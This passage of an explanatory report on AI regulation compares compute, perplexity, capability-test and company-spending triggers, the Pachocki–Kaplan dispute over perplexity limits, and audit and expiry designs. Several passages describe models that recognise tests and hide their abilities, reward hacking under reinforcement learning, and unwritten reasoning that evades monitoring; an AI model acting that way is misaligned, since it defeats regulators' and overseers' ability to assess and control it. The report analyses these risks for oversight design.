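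Compared with the two-of-three rule, the any-test rule greatly improves safety if the tests are independent, but barely improves it if they share the flaw. Either way, it produces about 4.3 more false positives among 40 models of which 8 are dangerous. That is about 6 false positives for each extra dangerous model caught if the tests are independent, and about 65 if they share the flaw. A regulator who considers a missed dangerous model 100 times as bad as a false positive should therefore choose the any-test rule in both cases. One who considers it 50 times as bad should choose that rule only if the tests are largely independent.

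### Measuring the overlap

An organiser can measure how much the tests' misses overlap by running every test on the same dangerous control models. The simplest statistic is the share of models missed by one test that another test also misses. In the example, this share is 20 percent for independent tests and about 76 percent for tests with the shared flaw.

Detecting a shared flaw takes fewer controls than measuring a low miss rate precisely. With 29 controls, two or more would escape all three tests only about 2 percent of the time if the tests were independent, but about 95 percent of the time if they shared the flaw. However, the controls must include the kind of model that triggers the flaw. If none of them is a reasoning model, a short length limit will go unnoticed.

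Some pairs of tests overlap very little. In the petition experiments, chatbots' effects on opinions were almost unrelated to their effects on petition signing, so an election regulator who tested both would have two different measures of political influence. A second opinion test on the same topic would mostly repeat the first.

### The dispute over perplexity

While legislators argued over compute, AI companies began discussing a different common measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

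Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

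Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

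At its recent pace, OpenAI would soon reach a limit in that range. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. OpenAI's unreleased November model is at 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If the pace holds, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

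One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it improves when training becomes more efficient. It also covers many abilities with one number and saturates less easily than benchmarks. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, so it could give warning of abilities that nobody is testing for yet.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives these figures from Kaplan's article, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

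| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also have similar pretraining scores. However, a change in how OpenAI's models split text may distort that comparison.

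Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the leading open-weight models, or 52 percent as fast (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for closed models, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies under a cap would put more money into the later stages of training.

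Kaplan also considers perplexity easy to game. A developer could change how the learning rate declines near the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data drift from what the model has learned. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so a worse figure doesn't hurt sales, whereas a developer can lower a capability score only by making a worse product or lying. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible metrics are easier to game, but agrees that a developer could trivially sabotage its model's perplexity on a given dataset.

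The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining may push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which is riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the task. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. It is thin because all four models come from one company and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise a test, which may have improved its behaviour. Kaplan also acknowledges that stronger pretraining carries its own risk, because models can then do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

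Companies would also have to agree on how to measure loss. If two models each have a total loss of 12 on the same passage, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would reach a per-token limit first. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, and OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment would not be hard. Companies would also need to use the same texts, since OpenAI measured its loss on its own code. Ivanov found that the choice between code and web text made little difference for open-weight models.

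Both companies would use several measurements, and they mainly disagree about which should come first. Pachocki proposed "other measurements" alongside perplexity, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan would add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research. On Anthropic's index, its own unreleased model scores 186.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. The scores aren't directly comparable because Anthropic tested its models with its best internal settings. Still, a limit on that index would probably bind Anthropic before OpenAI, so Kaplan's preference is hard to dismiss as self-interest.

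Kaplan has the better argument against using perplexity as the main limit, since the o3 example is the error a threshold should avoid. A capability index would also be risky as the only standard. It combines benchmarks, so a failed test run like DeepSeek-R1's could clear a strong model under every rule that used the index. Compute, perplexity and capability scores fail for partly different reasons, which is an argument for using more than one.

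### Mixed triggers

The table shows how four triggers would treat four invented models. "Yes" means that the trigger catches the model.

| Model | Compute above 10^26 FLOP | Capability test | Reach | Developer spends over $1 billion a year on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient leading model from a large company | No | Yes | Not before release | Yes |
| Strong model that a start-up distilled from it | No | Yes | No | No |
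| Strong model from a huge training run that underperforms on the test | Yes | No | Not before release | Yes |
| Weaker but very popular chatbot from a small company | No | No | Yes | No |

Each trigger alone misses at least two of the four models, but a rule that applies when any trigger is met catches all four. The spending trigger catches every model here that the compute trigger does, but the compute trigger would still be useful for a new company whose first large training run comes before its accounts show the spending.

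SB 53 and the RAISE Act already combine two triggers, but they require both to be met. Their heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Failing either condition is enough to avoid those duties, so if each condition independently missed 20 percent of dangerous models, the two together would miss 36 percent.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that a company's characteristics, such as its spending on AI research and development, should be the main trigger for regulation. Anthropic's disclosures strengthen their case. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26 FLOP, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and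 reinforcement learning need so much of it. A company that kept each run small would still struggle to hide billions of dollars of spending from an auditor.

Company triggers miss companies like the start-up in the table, which got a strong model cheaply. They can also cover too many models, because a large company makes many harmless ones. The law could use the company trigger to decide which companies must report and submit to testing, then use capability tests to decide which of their models need safeguards.

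### What each design protects against

| Design | Shared failure it addresses | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed triggers | A proxy that no longer tracks capability | Models that fall below every trigger |
| Separately built tests | A fault in one team's method | Models that recognise any test |
| Rotating hidden questions | Leaked or saturated questions | Faults in tools, grading or time limits |
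| Random audits | Faults that nobody has thought of | Faults that the audit shares with the test |
| Discretionary designation | Cases that the law's drafters didn't foresee | Models that officials judge by the same flawed test |
| Expiry dates | A cut-off that has gone out of date | Errors made before the date |

Tests built by separate teams can still fail on the same cases. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because different people tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

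Tests can also overlap because testers often use language models to write questions and grade answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If three test teams used similar models as graders, their results would tend to be wrong in the same way, and the rules based on them would tend to fail together, as if they all relied on one threshold. Regulators should therefore ask for different graders, tools and prompts, as well as different staff.

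Separate tests help much less when the model itself causes the errors. A model that recognises tests and hides its abilities could defeat all of them. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests as perplexity falls. To detect this, regulators need evidence that doesn't come from questioning the model, such as training records, logs of how the company's staff use it, and whistleblower reports.

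Each regulator that rotates hidden questions needs its own supply. If five countries draw from one bank, a single leak compromises all five tests.

A random audit can expose a shared flaw only if it uses different methods from the test it checks. If a regulator picks a tenth of the undesignated models at random every quarter, a dangerous model that stays on the market has a 34 percent chance of being audited within a year and a 57 percent chance within two. Random audits at that rate are too slow to be the main protection, but finding one dangerous model would give every regulator using the same test a reason to re-examine the models that passed it.

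Discretionary designation lets officials act on evidence that no formula includes. The European Commission has this power and could use it to designate N. Discretion adds less than it seems to if officials look first at the usual benchmarks. It also leaves developers less certain about their duties, and near an election it gives the government a choice that a fixed rule would not.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The legislature can ignore the advice and leave the threshold at 10^26 operations. An expiry date would push the legislature to decide, but if the threshold simply lapsed, a deadlock would end the rule. A safer law would name a stricter figure that takes effect unless the legislature chooses another. Regulators could also stagger their expiry dates so that one bad update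 doesn't reach every country at once.

### The case for common standards

Using different tests also causes problems. If every country had its own capability test, a developer couldn't work out before training which rules would apply to its model, and might have to pay for a dozen evaluations of the same abilities. Researchers would struggle to compare the results. Developers could also release each model first in the country whose test it was most likely to pass. This would pressure governments to weaken their tests. A shared threshold removes most of the incentive for this kind of forum shopping.

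Skilled testers are scarce too. If three governments pooled their budgets and built one test that missed 10 percent of dangerous models, it would miss fewer than the three tests with the shared flaw, which together miss 15 percent. It would also wrongly designate 5 percent of harmless models instead of 14 percent. Separate tests are worth their cost only if they fail on different models, so governments should measure how much the tests' failures overlap before paying for more of them.

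A shared standard is also easier to fix in one respect, because a single correction applies to everyone who uses it. But it may take years for every government to agree on the correction, and the flaw stays in every rule until they do.

### Common definitions, different tests

Governments could get many of these benefits by sharing definitions and reporting rules instead of the test. They could agree on what counts as one model, how to count its training compute, which target conditions matter, and how to report uncertainty and incidents. A developer would then prepare one technical file for all of them. Each government, or small group of governments, would build its own test for the same target conditions.

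Regulators could compare their tests' results if they ran every test on the same control models and published each test's catch rate and false-positive rate. If two tests later gave different results for a new model, officials could check which had done better on similar controls. The data would also show how much the tests overlap. The regulators would have to keep the controls confidential and replace them regularly, because otherwise the controls would become a shared weakness, just as a common threshold can.

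The governments would also need a rule for when one of them designates a model and the others don't. Automatically adopting every foreign designation would spread false positives. With five independent tests that each wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless models, every country would end up designating 23 percent of them. Ignoring foreign designations would waste the chance to catch a model that the local test missed. A sensible compromise is to let a foreign designation trigger a local re-test within a fixed period, such as 30 days, using different questions and tools. Foreign results on political persuasion should carry less weight, because a chatbot's effect varies so much between topics and countries.
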